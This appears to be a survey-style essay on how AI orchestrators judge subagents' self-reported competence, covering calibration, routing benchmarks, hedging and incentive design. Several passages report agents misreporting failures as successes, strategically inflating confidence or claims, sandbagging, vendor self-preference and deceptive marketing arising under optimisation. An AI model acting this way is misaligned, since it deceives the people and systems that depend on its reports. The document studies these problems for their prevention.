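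An agent's controller inserts a note headed "COMPETENCE VERDICT - DECIDED BY SYSTEM, BINDING". If the agent's listed abilities cover the task, the note tells the model that it is competent. If the model has to work outside that list, the note tells it to treat its own answer as unreliable.

These verdicts are based on declared abilities, while a separate mechanism tracks results. Neighbouring agents with the relevant ability score every output from 0 to 1, and the controller compares an agent's recent scores with its peers' scores on the same type of task. If the agent scores moderately below its peers, its work is reviewed more closely. If it scores far below them on two updates in a row, it is excluded from ordinary work but still gets occasional trial tasks, so it can return if it recovers.

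This approach is strongest when an agent has become worse without noticing. Chen and colleagues replaced the model behind two of six agents with a much weaker one and left their ability lists unchanged. One of the two looked at a figure with three corners and confidently called it a hexagon. Its reviewers disagreed at first, but after reading each other's reasons, they rejected the answer and replaced it with "triangle". Such an agent would probably give a poor forecast too, since the forecast would come from the same weak model.

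Leaving the decision to the delegator doesn't protect against failure when the delegator is the agent that has failed. Across three benchmarks, MeshHeal got 83.9% of answers right with the two degraded agents present. The best competing system got 80.7% and used more than twice as many tokens. A system that sent every task through one manager got only 42.4%, because the manager was one of the degraded agents.

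Records lag behind changes in an agent's competence, however. In a test where agents failed and were repaired at different times, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to exclude one degraded agent and 12 to exclude the other. After the researchers restored the agents' models, routing took about 45 tasks to return to normal. Reviewers have to catch a degraded agent's errors until the system excludes it, and after the repair the system keeps turning the agent away even though it is competent again.

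The ability lists were also unusually accurate, because Chen and colleagues built the agents to match them. They had found that listing abilities in a prompt doesn't make a model worse at unlisted ones. DeepSeek-Chat, for example, got 80% of questions right on the abilities they assigned to it and 81% on those they didn't. For the main experiments, they therefore gave each healthy agent a strong model for its listed abilities and a weak one for the rest. This is a sensible way to test routing, but it can't show how well a system would work with lists that developers wrote to attract customers.

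A wrong verdict may itself make a model less accurate. When the researchers told five models that they were unreliable at the unassigned abilities, four also became less accurate on the assigned ones. Three of those drops were small enough to be chance, but Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 56% to 34%.

In the migration example, the controller would find database migration on the agent's list, see good scores from jobs with domestic addresses, and tell the agent that it was competent. Neither the list nor the scores would show that the agent had trouble with address formats from forty countries. If this was the only migration agent, the system would have no peers to compare it with and no substitute if it failed. The experiments did not include this situation, because two healthy agents always shared each ability of a degraded one.

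The orchestrator does better to use the records to correct the subagent's forecast than to replace it. Suppose a subagent succeeds at 80% of its migrations overall, but at only 60% of those where it forecast less than 80%. If it now reports 75% and points out the foreign addresses, the orchestrator can take 60% as its estimate and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Reporting is therefore the best default. The subagent should refuse only tasks it can't do at all, and irreversible steps when nobody has acknowledged its warning.

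### Would a compliant model object?

Both refusing and reporting require the subagent to tell its delegator something unwelcome. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses two ideas from research on people to explain why a subagent might not do so.

The first is the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in capability, experience or authority wide enough to impede communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give too little instruction, and the junior one may not voice a concern. Similarly, a capable orchestrator might overestimate the migration agent and send it a job that is too hard. The agent might then be reluctant to challenge the request, because its training inclines it to agree and follow instructions.

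The second idea is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically. Tomašev and colleagues argue that in current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with whatever falls inside them. A request to migrate a database breaks no safety rule, so nothing prompts the agent to ask whether the job makes sense. They want agents to recognise when an apparently safe request is ambiguous enough to question or take to a human.

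The evidence from aviation and medicine is about people and applies to AI agents only by analogy. Tomašev and colleagues write only that a subagent "may potentially" be reluctant to object. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues gives a little evidence against such reluctance, since models did decline work they expected to fail at. But the experiment gave them the option to decline, and no superior was asking them to accept.

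An experiment could test the idea directly by giving a model the same migration twice, once as a request from an equal and once from an orchestrator with authority over it. Comparing the model's stated probability of success in each case would be as important as comparing how often it refuses. If the probability rises when a superior asks, then having the model report a number doesn't prevent deference.

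Tomašev and colleagues also recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database. This seems to conflict with their warning, because those are the tasks on which a delegator most needs to hear objections. The recommendation and the warning are compatible if a steeper gradient restricts who may authorise the action but leaves every agent free to object. However, an agent trained to defer may not distinguish between leaving the decision to others and withholding its objections.

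### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish a description of how they want their models to behave, and train the models towards it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". If Claude does only part of a task, or does it less well than it could, it should make this clear. It should avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means intentionally giving a worse response while implying that it is Claude's best. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it should be open about not helping.

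A migration agent that deliberately skipped the foreign addresses would break the ban on sandbagging unless it reported converting only the domestic ones. But the ban covers only deliberate shortfalls, so an agent that wrongly believes its script works can comply in good faith and still mislead the orchestrator.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar rule for instructions that are beyond a model's capabilities. The model should say explicitly what it can't do and attempt the rest, or refuse if it has no way to proceed. This rule fits better when the agent has never seen the database system than when a migration has a 60% chance of success. For irreversible actions, OpenAI suggests precautions such as backups and trial runs, which would help in either case.

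OpenAI's rule about expressing uncertainty may be easy to override. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, lists "Express uncertainty" in an earlier version of the spec as a guideline, the level of rule that context alone can override. An orchestrator that asks for "only the SQL" might therefore get a script without a warning, even if its developer just wanted output that a program could read. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

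Both documents also cover messages between agents. A Claude orchestrator has the same role for its Claude subagents as a business or user has for Claude, so the subagents should generally follow its instructions. Askell and colleagues want Claude to bring the same values to other AI systems as to humans in the same roles, which would make a false forecast to an orchestrator as wrong as one to a person. The orchestrator should treat what a subagent returns as information, not as an instruction. OpenAI likewise gives tool and assistant outputs no authority by default.

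An orchestrator is therefore free to overrule a subagent that writes "do not run this script on the live database", so the warning protects the database only if the orchestrator takes it seriously.

Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests to measure how closely models follow OpenAI's document.

### Hedges in a chain of agents

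The delegator may itself be working for another agent. Suppose the orchestrator asks a release agent to deliver the new checkout. The release agent asks the migration agent for the script, and the migration agent asks a third agent for rules for splitting an address into its parts. Each of these three agents has an 85% chance of doing its part correctly when its inputs are right. The release works only if all three succeed, and the chance of that is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%.

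Now suppose the migration agent receives a hedge about the rules but leaves it out and reports only its own 85%. The release agent multiplies this by its own 85% and reports 72%. An orchestrator that requires at least 70% goes ahead when it should have stopped. If the release agent also leaves out the migration agent's hedge, the orchestrator receives 85%. No agent further up the chain can tell from the number that a hedge is missing.

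Small overstatements also compound. If each of the three agents reports 95% when the true figure is 85%, the product is 86% instead of 61%, so errors of 10 points become an error of about 25 points.

These products assume that the failures are independent, and they often won't be. The release succeeds 85% of the time if all three agents fail on exactly the same jobs, such as those with foreign addresses, but only 55% of the time if no two of them ever fail on the same job. In a more plausible case, one job in ten causes all three agents to fail, and their other failures are independent. If each agent still succeeds 85% of the time, the release succeeds about 76% of the time.

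A shared weakness makes a chain of necessary steps more reliable than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest, but it makes checks less reliable. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of bad scripts will both miss 9% of them if their errors are independent. If a shared weakness makes them miss the same scripts, they will both miss 30%.

An intermediate agent should therefore pass on more than a single percentage. The migration agent should repeat the warning about the address rules, list the affected records, and give its own forecast separately, along with what that forecast assumes. If its 85% already allows for mistakes in the rules, a delegator that multiplies it by another 85% counts the same doubt twice and gets 72%. If the agent has tested the rules on every foreign address and fixed the errors, it can drop the warning, but it should report the test. Naming the model behind each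 step would help the orchestrator judge whether the errors are likely to coincide.

Delegators also have to pass some information down the chain. The agent that writes the address rules can't know how careful to be unless someone tells it that the script will change live data and whether a backup exists. Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain each agent will act as an "unthinking router", and a small misunderstanding of what the user wants will spread to every agent below. OpenAI requires a model that delegates to keep its subagents within the scope the user agreed to, including limits on tools, time and cost. A delegator could state the lowest acceptable chance of success along with those limits.

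It is unclear how often hedges disappear in real chains. The undisclosed gaps in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues could mean that orchestrators dropped their subagents' warnings, or that nobody noticed the missing files.

### When hedging becomes noise

If every agent in a chain passes on every doubt, the orchestrator may get a page of warnings on each job and stop reading them. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary caveats and needless check-ins on simple tasks among Claude's possible faults. OpenAI warns that frequent requests for trivial confirmations could lead users to approve everything automatically.

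How useful a hedge is depends on how much more often, or more strongly, the agent hedges on tasks that fail than on tasks that succeed. Suppose two agents each do 100 migrations, and each agent fails on 30 of them.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on the 30 failures | 24 | 24 |
| Hedges on the 70 successes | 56 | 14 |
| Failure rate when the agent hedges | 30% | 63% |
| Failure rate when it doesn't | 30% | 10% |

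C and D each hedge on 24 of their 30 failures. But C also hedges on 80% of its successes, so its scripts are just as likely to fail with a hedge as without one. An orchestrator that checks every hedged script makes 80 checks for C and 38 for D. For C, it would do as well on average by checking 80 scripts at random.

The same test applies to percentages. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts were uniformly lower during the bug search, so they would have given an orchestrator almost no new information about which patches to check.

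An agent that fails at most of its tasks should hedge on most of them. Even one that hedges on every task can be informative if its warnings differ and match where the errors tend to be. If it warns that "foreign addresses may be wrong" on one job and that "the undo step is untested" on the next, the orchestrator knows what to check each time.

The orchestrator needs to keep a separate record of hedges and outcomes for each agent. It can safely ignore agent C's hedges, but if it learns from C to ignore all hedges, it will miss agent D's warnings about 24 bad scripts.

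## What should a delegator do with an agent's description of itself?

An orchestrator can use its records to separate useful hedges from noise and to correct what an agent or its developer claimed before any work began. A description with no record behind it deserves little weight. In a large experiment from spring 2026, measured success rates helped orchestrators choose better subagents, but summaries of public claims did not. Even so, the better choices barely changed the final results.

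### Choosing among eleven models

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 11 models from seven companies as an orchestrator, with the other ten available as subagents. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small ones such as MiniMax-M2.5. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. GAIA asks questions that take research and tools to answer, τ-bench simulates customer service, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. An orchestrator could do a task itself or send any part of it to a named subagent, which saw only the text of that request.

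The researchers used a fifth of the tasks to measure how often each model succeeded at seven skills, such as retrieving information and handling long inputs. They ran the other 425 tasks with every orchestrator under five conditions, which makes 23,375 task instances. In one condition, the orchestrator knew only its peers' names. In three others, its prompt also described each peer, using one of these sources:

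- **Curated public claims.** One person summarised the vendors' own reports and public leaderboards.
- **Measured pass rates.** A program calculated them from the set-aside tasks.
- **Judges' summaries.** Two outside models read the records of those tasks and described each peer's strengths and weaknesses.

In the fifth condition, the prompt contained no descriptions, but the orchestrator could look up the measured pass rates with a tool.

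The curated card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported the vendor's score of 77.3% on a tool-use benchmark and described it as the leading public result. The measured card listed successes in 41 of 52 tasks that tested calling tools correctly and 12 of 22 that tested handling long inputs.

For each delegation, the researchers worked out which skill was being used and checked whether the orchestrator had picked the peer with the highest measured pass rate for that skill. Choosing at random would pick that peer 10% of the time.

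| What the orchestrator had | Delegations scored | Sent to the best-suited peer | GAIA score | τ-bench score | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 40.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Curated public claims | 227 | 7.5% | 39.5% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Judges' summaries | 233 | 15.5% | 39.3% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
| Measured pass rates in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% | 40.3% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
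| Measured pass rates on demand | 122 | 29.5% | 40.8% | 69.4% | 53.9% |

Orchestrators chose the best-suited peer about half as often when given curated claims as when given names alone. Of the five conditions, curated claims are the closest to what a developer might put on an agent card, although an outside curator wrote them.

The comparison favours the measured pass rates, however, because the same rates defined which peer was best suited. Orchestrators that read them could see which peer counted as best, and even then they chose another one seven times out of ten. The curated claims may have described real strengths that the set-aside tasks didn't measure. Some of the rates also came from very few tasks. Opus 4.7's 82% for following a company's policy was 9 successes in 11, so the peer rated best for a skill may sometimes have ranked first by chance.

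Gao, Wang and colleagues recommend giving orchestrators such information through a tool instead of in the prompt. They suggest that an orchestrator weighs a card more carefully when it has chosen to look the card up. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for using measured rates. If the delegations were independent, a gap as large as the one between 20.8% and 29.5% would appear by chance about one time in fifteen.

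### Why better choices barely changed the scores

None of the four kinds of description changed average quality by more than about one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

One reason is that the orchestrators rarely delegated. On τ-bench, they did so 89 times in 7,260 task instances. On GAIA, they averaged 0.41 delegations per task when they saw only their peers' names and 0.19 when they could look up pass rates. With pass rates, the share of scored delegations that went to the best-suited peer doubled, from 48 of 339 to 36 of 122, even though the number of such delegations fell. Access to the records mostly reduced poor delegations, which saved about one cent per GAIA task.

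By a rough calculation, the effect on quality would be small. Suppose that choosing the best-suited peer instead of another raises a task's chance of success by 20 percentage points. With 0.19 delegations per GAIA task and an additional 15% of them going to the best-suited peer, the average score would rise by 0.19 × 0.15 × 20, or about 0.6 points. The experiment was too small to detect that reliably.

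The averages also hide large differences between orchestrators. On GAIA, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40.6% to 57.1% when it could look up pass rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse with every kind of description. Each combination ran only once, so some of these differences are probably luck.

Gao, Wang and colleagues also estimated how well the orchestrators would have done if each had sent the whole task to the best-suited peer and that peer had succeeded at its measured rate. The scores would have been 67.5% on GAIA, 84.8% on τ-bench and 84.9% on BFCL, 15 to 31 points above the scores with names only. The estimate also assumes that a peer loses nothing by not seeing the earlier steps. If peers reached only 70% of their measured rates, the gap would shrink to between 6 and 19 points.

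With only the agents' names to go on, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% on GAIA and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17%. MiniMax could have closed most of this gap by sending every question to Gemini, so much of the gap has little to do with how well agents are described. Detailed descriptions should matter more when the available agents are about equally good overall but have different strengths.

Delegating work can also lower its quality. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents that used search tools directly with orchestrators that could delegate. The orchestrators did worse in 22 of 32 combinations of models and question sets, and better in 7. An orchestrator that chooses a better peer may still do worse than if it had kept the task.

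An orchestrator may use results instead of descriptions to learn how to divide work. *E³-Orch* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one to choose between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. During training, the share of calls to the cheap model rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on tasks in a simulated household.

### Names and wording

Some orchestrators favoured models from their own vendor. GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI's other model 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, in about 19 of its 52 delegations instead of the expected 5. The ratio was about 1.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The Claude models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its vendor's other model less often than chance would predict. These ratios don't prove bias, because the model from the same vendor may sometimes have been a good choice.

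A similar pattern appears when models grade other agents' work. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents more favourably than GPT-5.5 did. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two judges' ratings was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. A developer could reduce the problem by giving subagents neutral labels and showing the orchestrator only their records.

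Removing confident language may also help. *Nudgeability* (2026) found that wording that expressed confidence or doubt changed open-weight models' delegation rates by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a question had little to do with whether it could answer that question alone. If descriptions of peers have a similar effect, "41 of 52 tasks" is a safer entry on a card than "industry-leading".

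### Cards built from observed work

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from information about subagents. Its orchestrators could not use tools or answer tasks themselves, so every result depended on the subagents. An orchestrator chose among six models, each with a description written from public information.

The researchers then used language models to turn the records of earlier runs into three kinds of advice: reusable workflows, short tips and a card for each subagent model. For the cards, they told the language models to give evidence about each subagent model's real behaviour, "not about advertised capabilities". With all three kinds of advice, GPT-5.4's score as orchestrator rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on finding the causes of software failures, from 48.2 to 54.7 on writing long texts and from 38.7 to 41.6 on broad web searches. Its score hardly changed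 on questions about many documents.

Removing the model cards lowered the average score by 2.49 points, compared with 1.75 for the tips and 1.22 for the workflows. This order could easily be due to chance, since each task had only 50 examples and scores typically varied by about a point between repeated runs. Gao, Jin and colleagues collected the advice from runs on SwarmBench and don't describe a separate set of test problems, so part of the gain may come from having seen the same problems before.

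Advice from one kind of task could lower an agent's score on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.1 on web searches without advice, 23.6 with advice from earlier web searches, and 11.4 with advice from the document questions. A delegator should therefore be careful about using an agent's record on one kind of work to predict how it will do on another.

### Letting outcomes correct a claim

*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) describes a simple way to combine an agent's claim about itself with its track record. The delegator treats the claimed success rate as if it were the result of a few earlier tasks. As real outcomes arrive, they gradually outweigh the claim.

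The number of imaginary tasks is the prior strength, k. If an agent claims a success rate of c and then succeeds at s of n real tasks, the estimate is

(kc + s)/(k + n).

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. With a prior strength of 4, a claim of 0.9 counts as 3.6 successes and 0.4 failures. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 40% and its results match that rate exactly.

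| Real tasks completed | Estimate after a claim of 0.9 | Estimate after an honest claim of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10 | (3.6 + 4)/14 = 0.54 | (1.6 + 4)/14 = 0.40 |
| 100 | (3.6 + 40)/104 = 0.42 | (1.6 + 40)/104 = 0.40 |

The prior strength determines how long an inflated claim pays off. Qiao's method also subtracts a penalty for thin evidence, equal to half the standard deviation of the Beta distribution. If the estimate is m, the agent's score is

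m − 0.5 × √(m(1 − m)/(k + n + 1)).

Suppose a rival honestly claimed 0.6 and then succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks, which gives it a score of 0.58. The agent that claimed 0.9 would win about four tasks before its score fell below the rival's. With a prior strength of 20, it would win about 28.

The penalty works well once an agent has a record, but badly before that. A new agent that claims 0.9 loses 0.07, while one that honestly claims 0.4 loses 0.11. An agent that claims to be certain of success loses nothing, because a Beta distribution with no imaginary failures has no spread. A safer rule would start every new agent at the average success rate of earlier newcomers, or of those that made a similar claim. Qiao also assumes that agents cooperate and don't misreport strategically. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) found that if some agents inflate their scores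 on purpose, choosing by claimed quality can do worse than choosing at random.

### Separate records for different kinds of task

Qiao's method keeps a separate estimate for each kind of task. Suppose the migration agent claimed 0.9 and has since succeeded at 38 of 40 jobs with domestic addresses and 4 of 10 with foreign ones. A single record gives an estimate of 0.84 for any new job, while separate records give 0.95 for domestic addresses and 0.54 for foreign ones. If a job needs a 75% chance of success, a delegator using the single record would wrongly approve the next job with foreign addresses.

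How two models compare can depend on the task. Qiao tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on short programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91% of the easier ones and Claude 90%, but on the harder ones GPT-4o solved 38% and Claude 57%. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (2026) also found that the model people preferred varied substantially with the type of task.

Qiao then tested the whole method on two benchmarks. On GAIA, a team of three GPT-4o agents answered 44.2% correctly, compared with 38.1% when the system kept one record per skill. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, two agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 31.4%, compared with 22.3% with one record per skill. Nearly all of the SWE-bench gain came from issues with connected parts, which the system had often assigned to an agent suited to small edits when it used a single record. With separate records but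 no penalty for thin evidence, the agents resolved 26.5%, so both parts of the method seem to have helped.

Both models date from 2024, and it is unclear how much the method would help with current ones. The GAIA test also used the benchmark's own difficulty labels, which a working orchestrator wouldn't have. A simple text rule sorted the SWE-bench issues and was right about 85% of the time in a sample. When Qiao reduced the sorting accuracy to 50%, the score fell to 21.8%, slightly below the score with a single record.

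Dividing the record too finely also does harm, because it leaves too few tasks in each category. Moving from 3 kinds of task to 12 lowered the GAIA score from 44.2% to 39.5%. Each new category also starts with no results to check an inflated claim against. A delegator could begin with a few broad categories and split one only when it has enough results to show a difference.

### Keeping the record accurate

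An agent's track record can correct its claims only if somebody checks the outcomes. If the orchestrator counts every "done" as a success, an agent that succeeds at 40% of its tasks and reports three quarters of its failures as successes, about the rate Advani found on AppWorld, would have a recorded success rate of 85%. The record would then support the agent's inflated claim.

Records also lag behind changes in an agent's competence, as they did in the MeshHeal experiments. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 of its first 100 tasks, and then its developer replaces the model behind it and the success rate drops to 20%. If all results count equally, the estimated success rate will take 75 more tasks to fall to 60%. If the orchestrator reduces the weight of all earlier results by 5% after each task, it will take about 11. Discounting earlier results makes the estimate noisier, so starting a new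 record whenever the developer announces a new version would be better still.

### Correcting forecasts before an auction

Qiao's method corrects a standing claim, whereas *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) corrects the confidence that an agent states for a particular piece of work. The system usually splits a question into steps and asks each available model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that it can do a step. It then chooses the model with the best combination of corrected confidence and cost, though in the main tests cost only broke near-ties. Zhou and colleagues call this an auction, but the winner neither pays nor earns anything.

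The correction relies on public benchmarks with known answers. The system groups similar questions and learns how stated confidence relates to actual success in each group. For a new step, it finds the most similar group and applies that group's correction. If it can check its results as it works, for example with unit tests, it can keep adjusting the correction.

Raw confidence was badly inflated. The correction reduced expected calibration error from 0.222 to 0.023 for one Grok 4.1 model and from 0.182 to 0.100 for Qwen3-VL, a vision model. The table shows how the correction affected the system's accuracy.

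| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

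When agents bid their raw confidence, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This is a form of the winner's curse, because the highest bid often comes from the agent that overestimates itself most.

Some of the gains with corrected confidence are less impressive than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. The MMLU-Pro result used the correct answers as feedback during the test. Without that feedback, the score was 70.7%, compared with 70.0% for splitting the questions into steps without an auction.

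The largest gain was on SPIQA, where the two models had different strengths. Grok found the right material 85% of the time, compared with 67% for Qwen, but Qwen did better at the reasoning that followed. The benchmark data used to fit the correction included SPIQA's validation questions, so the system had learned from very similar work.

On SciCode, the auction was only 0.2 points better than the best single model. A simpler method, which called the stronger model when several answers from the weaker one disagreed, scored 45.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the auction's weak result to a mismatch between the scientific tasks and the calibration data, which took its programming examples from competitions. An orchestrator that corrects a migration agent's forecasts with results from programming puzzles could have the same problem.

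### What recalibration can't add

Recalibration can help a delegator choose between agents without making either agent better at recognising its own failures. Suppose one agent reports 95% confidence on every task and succeeds at 60%, while another reports 80% and succeeds at 80%. An auction based on raw confidence always picks the first agent, but correcting each agent's confidence to match its success rate makes the auction always pick the second, which is better. Each agent's forecast is still the same for every task, like Agent A's flat 60% in the scoring example, so it doesn't help the delegator predict which tasks will fail.

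Most corrections to a single agent's forecasts stretch or compress the scale without changing the forecasts' order, so the AUROC stays the same. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that no correction of this kind can raise it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), recalibration improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. *Pinocchio* (2026) used a separate program to estimate whether models' answers were right. In subject areas the program had not been trained on, about 100 labelled examples restored its calibration but not its lost discrimination.

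A correction can change how an agent's forecasts rank. For example, if its 95% forecasts fail more often than its 75% forecasts, the orchestrator can learn to rank the 75% forecasts higher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes that histogram binning, which replaces each range of forecasts with its observed success rate, can change the order in this way. Agora uses this method. But no correction based only on the forecast can separate two tasks with the same forecast.

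Suppose the migration agent estimates a 90% chance of success before each of 100 jobs. It succeeds on 45 of the 50 jobs with domestic addresses and 15 of the 50 with foreign ones. Recalibration can only change every 90% forecast to 60%. If the orchestrator also knows the type of address, it can forecast 90% for domestic jobs and 30% for foreign ones. Compared with recalibration alone, this raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81 and improves the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15.

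The address type, not the agent's percentage, helps an orchestrator better predict which jobs will succeed. The orchestrator may not know that address type matters until a subagent mentions it. A subagent that always says 90% can still be useful if it adds "this one has foreign addresses", because the orchestrator can then start a separate record for those jobs.

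## Why would an agent overstate its competence, and can incentives prevent it?

An agent that overstates its chance of success may be honestly mistaken, or it may report something other than what it believes. Suppose the migration agent tells the orchestrator that it has an 80% chance of converting the addresses correctly, when the evidence supports only 60%. The orchestrator can't tell from the number alone whether the agent believes it, or believes 60% and says 80% because the higher number is more likely to win the job.

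An agent that overstates its competence by mistake needs better information, such as a record of its past results. Rewarding it for accuracy won't help if it doesn't know which of its tasks will fail. If the agent instead reports more confidence than it has, the payoffs need to change. Correcting its forecasts based on past ones, as in the *Agora* auction, may stop working because the agent can adapt. Once the orchestrator has learned to read "80%" as 60%, an agent that gains from being chosen can start saying 95%.

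### Honest bids from mistaken agents

Mistaken beliefs can do a lot of damage even when nobody has a reason to lie. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to forecast their success and token use on 93 software issues from SWE-bench Lite. A program turned each forecast into the lowest price at which the model would expect to break even. The model won a simulated auction if this price was below a randomly drawn limit of up to one dollar. Under the auction's payment rule, a bidder does best by bidding its true break-even price.

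Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6% of the issues. Gemini's forecasts averaged 92.9%, and it won 84.6% of its auctions. GPT-5.2's averaged 63.2%, and it won 5.4%. The gap is so large because a failure cost the bidder two dollars. A model that put its chance of success below two thirds needed more than a dollar to break even, so it could never win. (Five of the six models underestimated themselves, unlike the coding agents discussed earlier, probably because these issues were easier for them.)

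Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short summary of its own past results. Expected calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profit stayed at about eight cents per task because the models still didn't predict accurately enough which tasks they would fail.

Rewards can make a model reveal what it already knows. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a 2025 pilot study, models bet fictional coins on their answers. About 99% of the largest bets were right, and small bets were right much less often, so the size of a bet indicated how confident the model was. But betting did not make the answers significantly more accurate.

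### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was the used-car market, where a bad car is called a "lemon". *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the argument to open networks of agents.

Suppose half of the migration agents on a network succeed at 92% of their jobs and the other half at 55%, but all make the same claim on their agent cards. A delegator that values a correct migration at 100 would pay up to 92 for a reliable agent and 55 for an unreliable one. Since it can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average, 73.5, for either. If reliability costs a developer an extra 20 per job in computing and testing, the developer earns nothing extra in return and can either cut the expense or leave the market. Either choice lowers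 the average quality, so delegators pay less and the next reliable agent has even less reason to stay, until only the 55% agents remain.

An unreliable agent that passes for a reliable one gains 92 − 55 = 37 per job. Claims of reliability can stay honest only if making them costs an unreliable agent more than 37 and a reliable agent no more than that. Suppose delegators trust only agents that have passed a demanding test, and passing costs a reliable agent 10 and an unreliable one 50. A reliable agent takes the test because 92 − 10 = 82 is more than the 55 it would earn otherwise, but an unreliable agent doesn't, because 92 − 50 = 42 is less than 55. If passing cost the unreliable agent only 30, it would overclaim, and delegators could no longer use the test to distinguish the two. A flat fee of 50 wouldn't work either, since reliable agents would also refuse to pay it.

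Some of the cost of overclaiming can come later, when delegators catch the agent and stop paying it the higher price. Mittal puts this loss at roughly

δ/(1 − δ) × p × g,

where g is the gain from overclaiming once, p is the chance of detection in each period, and δ is how much the agent values income one period later compared with income now. If δ is 0.95 and p is 10%, the loss is 1.9 times the gain, which is enough to deter overclaiming. If p is 5%, it is 0.95 times the gain, which falls just short. This deterrent depends on lasting identities, because an agent that can come back under a new name loses very little. It also doesn't help delegators with newcomers, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) expects hidden quality to be an especially large problem for new agents.

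Mittal's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments on real agents. Its simulation contains no language model, and Mittal chose its reliability figures of 92% and 55%, so the market's collapse in the simulation illustrates the proof without testing it. The paper also describes overclaiming as "a faithful report of a wrong self-belief", which doesn't fit the lemons argument well. A higher penalty for lying can't deter an agent that sincerely believes its claim, although a test could still expose the error. The argument fits developers better, since they decide how much to spend on reliability and what to write on the card.

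*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the condition, although its agents sold goods, not their own services. GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. A seller earned $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality. When only buyers' ratings restrained the sellers, about 13% of sales were counterfeit. In a second market, sellers could back a claim with an $8 stake. If a buyer successfully challenged the claim, the seller lost the stake, which turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. The counterfeit share fell to 3%, and buyers and sellers both earned more.

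This supports the idea that a large enough penalty reduces false claims, but each market ran only five times. In other runs, where sellers could exchange messages, the market with ratings alone averaged 7 to 10 counterfeit sales, compared with 46 in the original version. The messages were therefore associated with an even larger drop than the stakes were.

### Inside a single company

Much of the lemons argument doesn't apply when one company runs all the agents. A specialist inside Eon's service earns no fee and can't leave for a better market. The company can also test it and record its results. The argument applies more to the agent that a customer's team might plug in, because Eon can't see its code and the team may want people to use it.

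Fradkin and Krishnan reply that even a company with full access to a model can't predict exactly which tasks it will solve. That is true, but it only gives the company a reason to ask the agent for a forecast and doesn't explain why the agent would distort one. Their trial gives no sign that a company gains by making its agents compete. When six models bid for 50 software tasks, the system solved 23, compared with 27 when a single model assigned the work. An earlier run of the same bidding system had solved 29, so the difference between 23 and 27 could easily be chance.

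Inflated descriptions can still spread inside a company even if no agent or employee intends to mislead anyone. This happens if the company tries several descriptions of each specialist and keeps the one that brings in the most work. Training can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win simulated sales. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

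### Why a proper score is not enough

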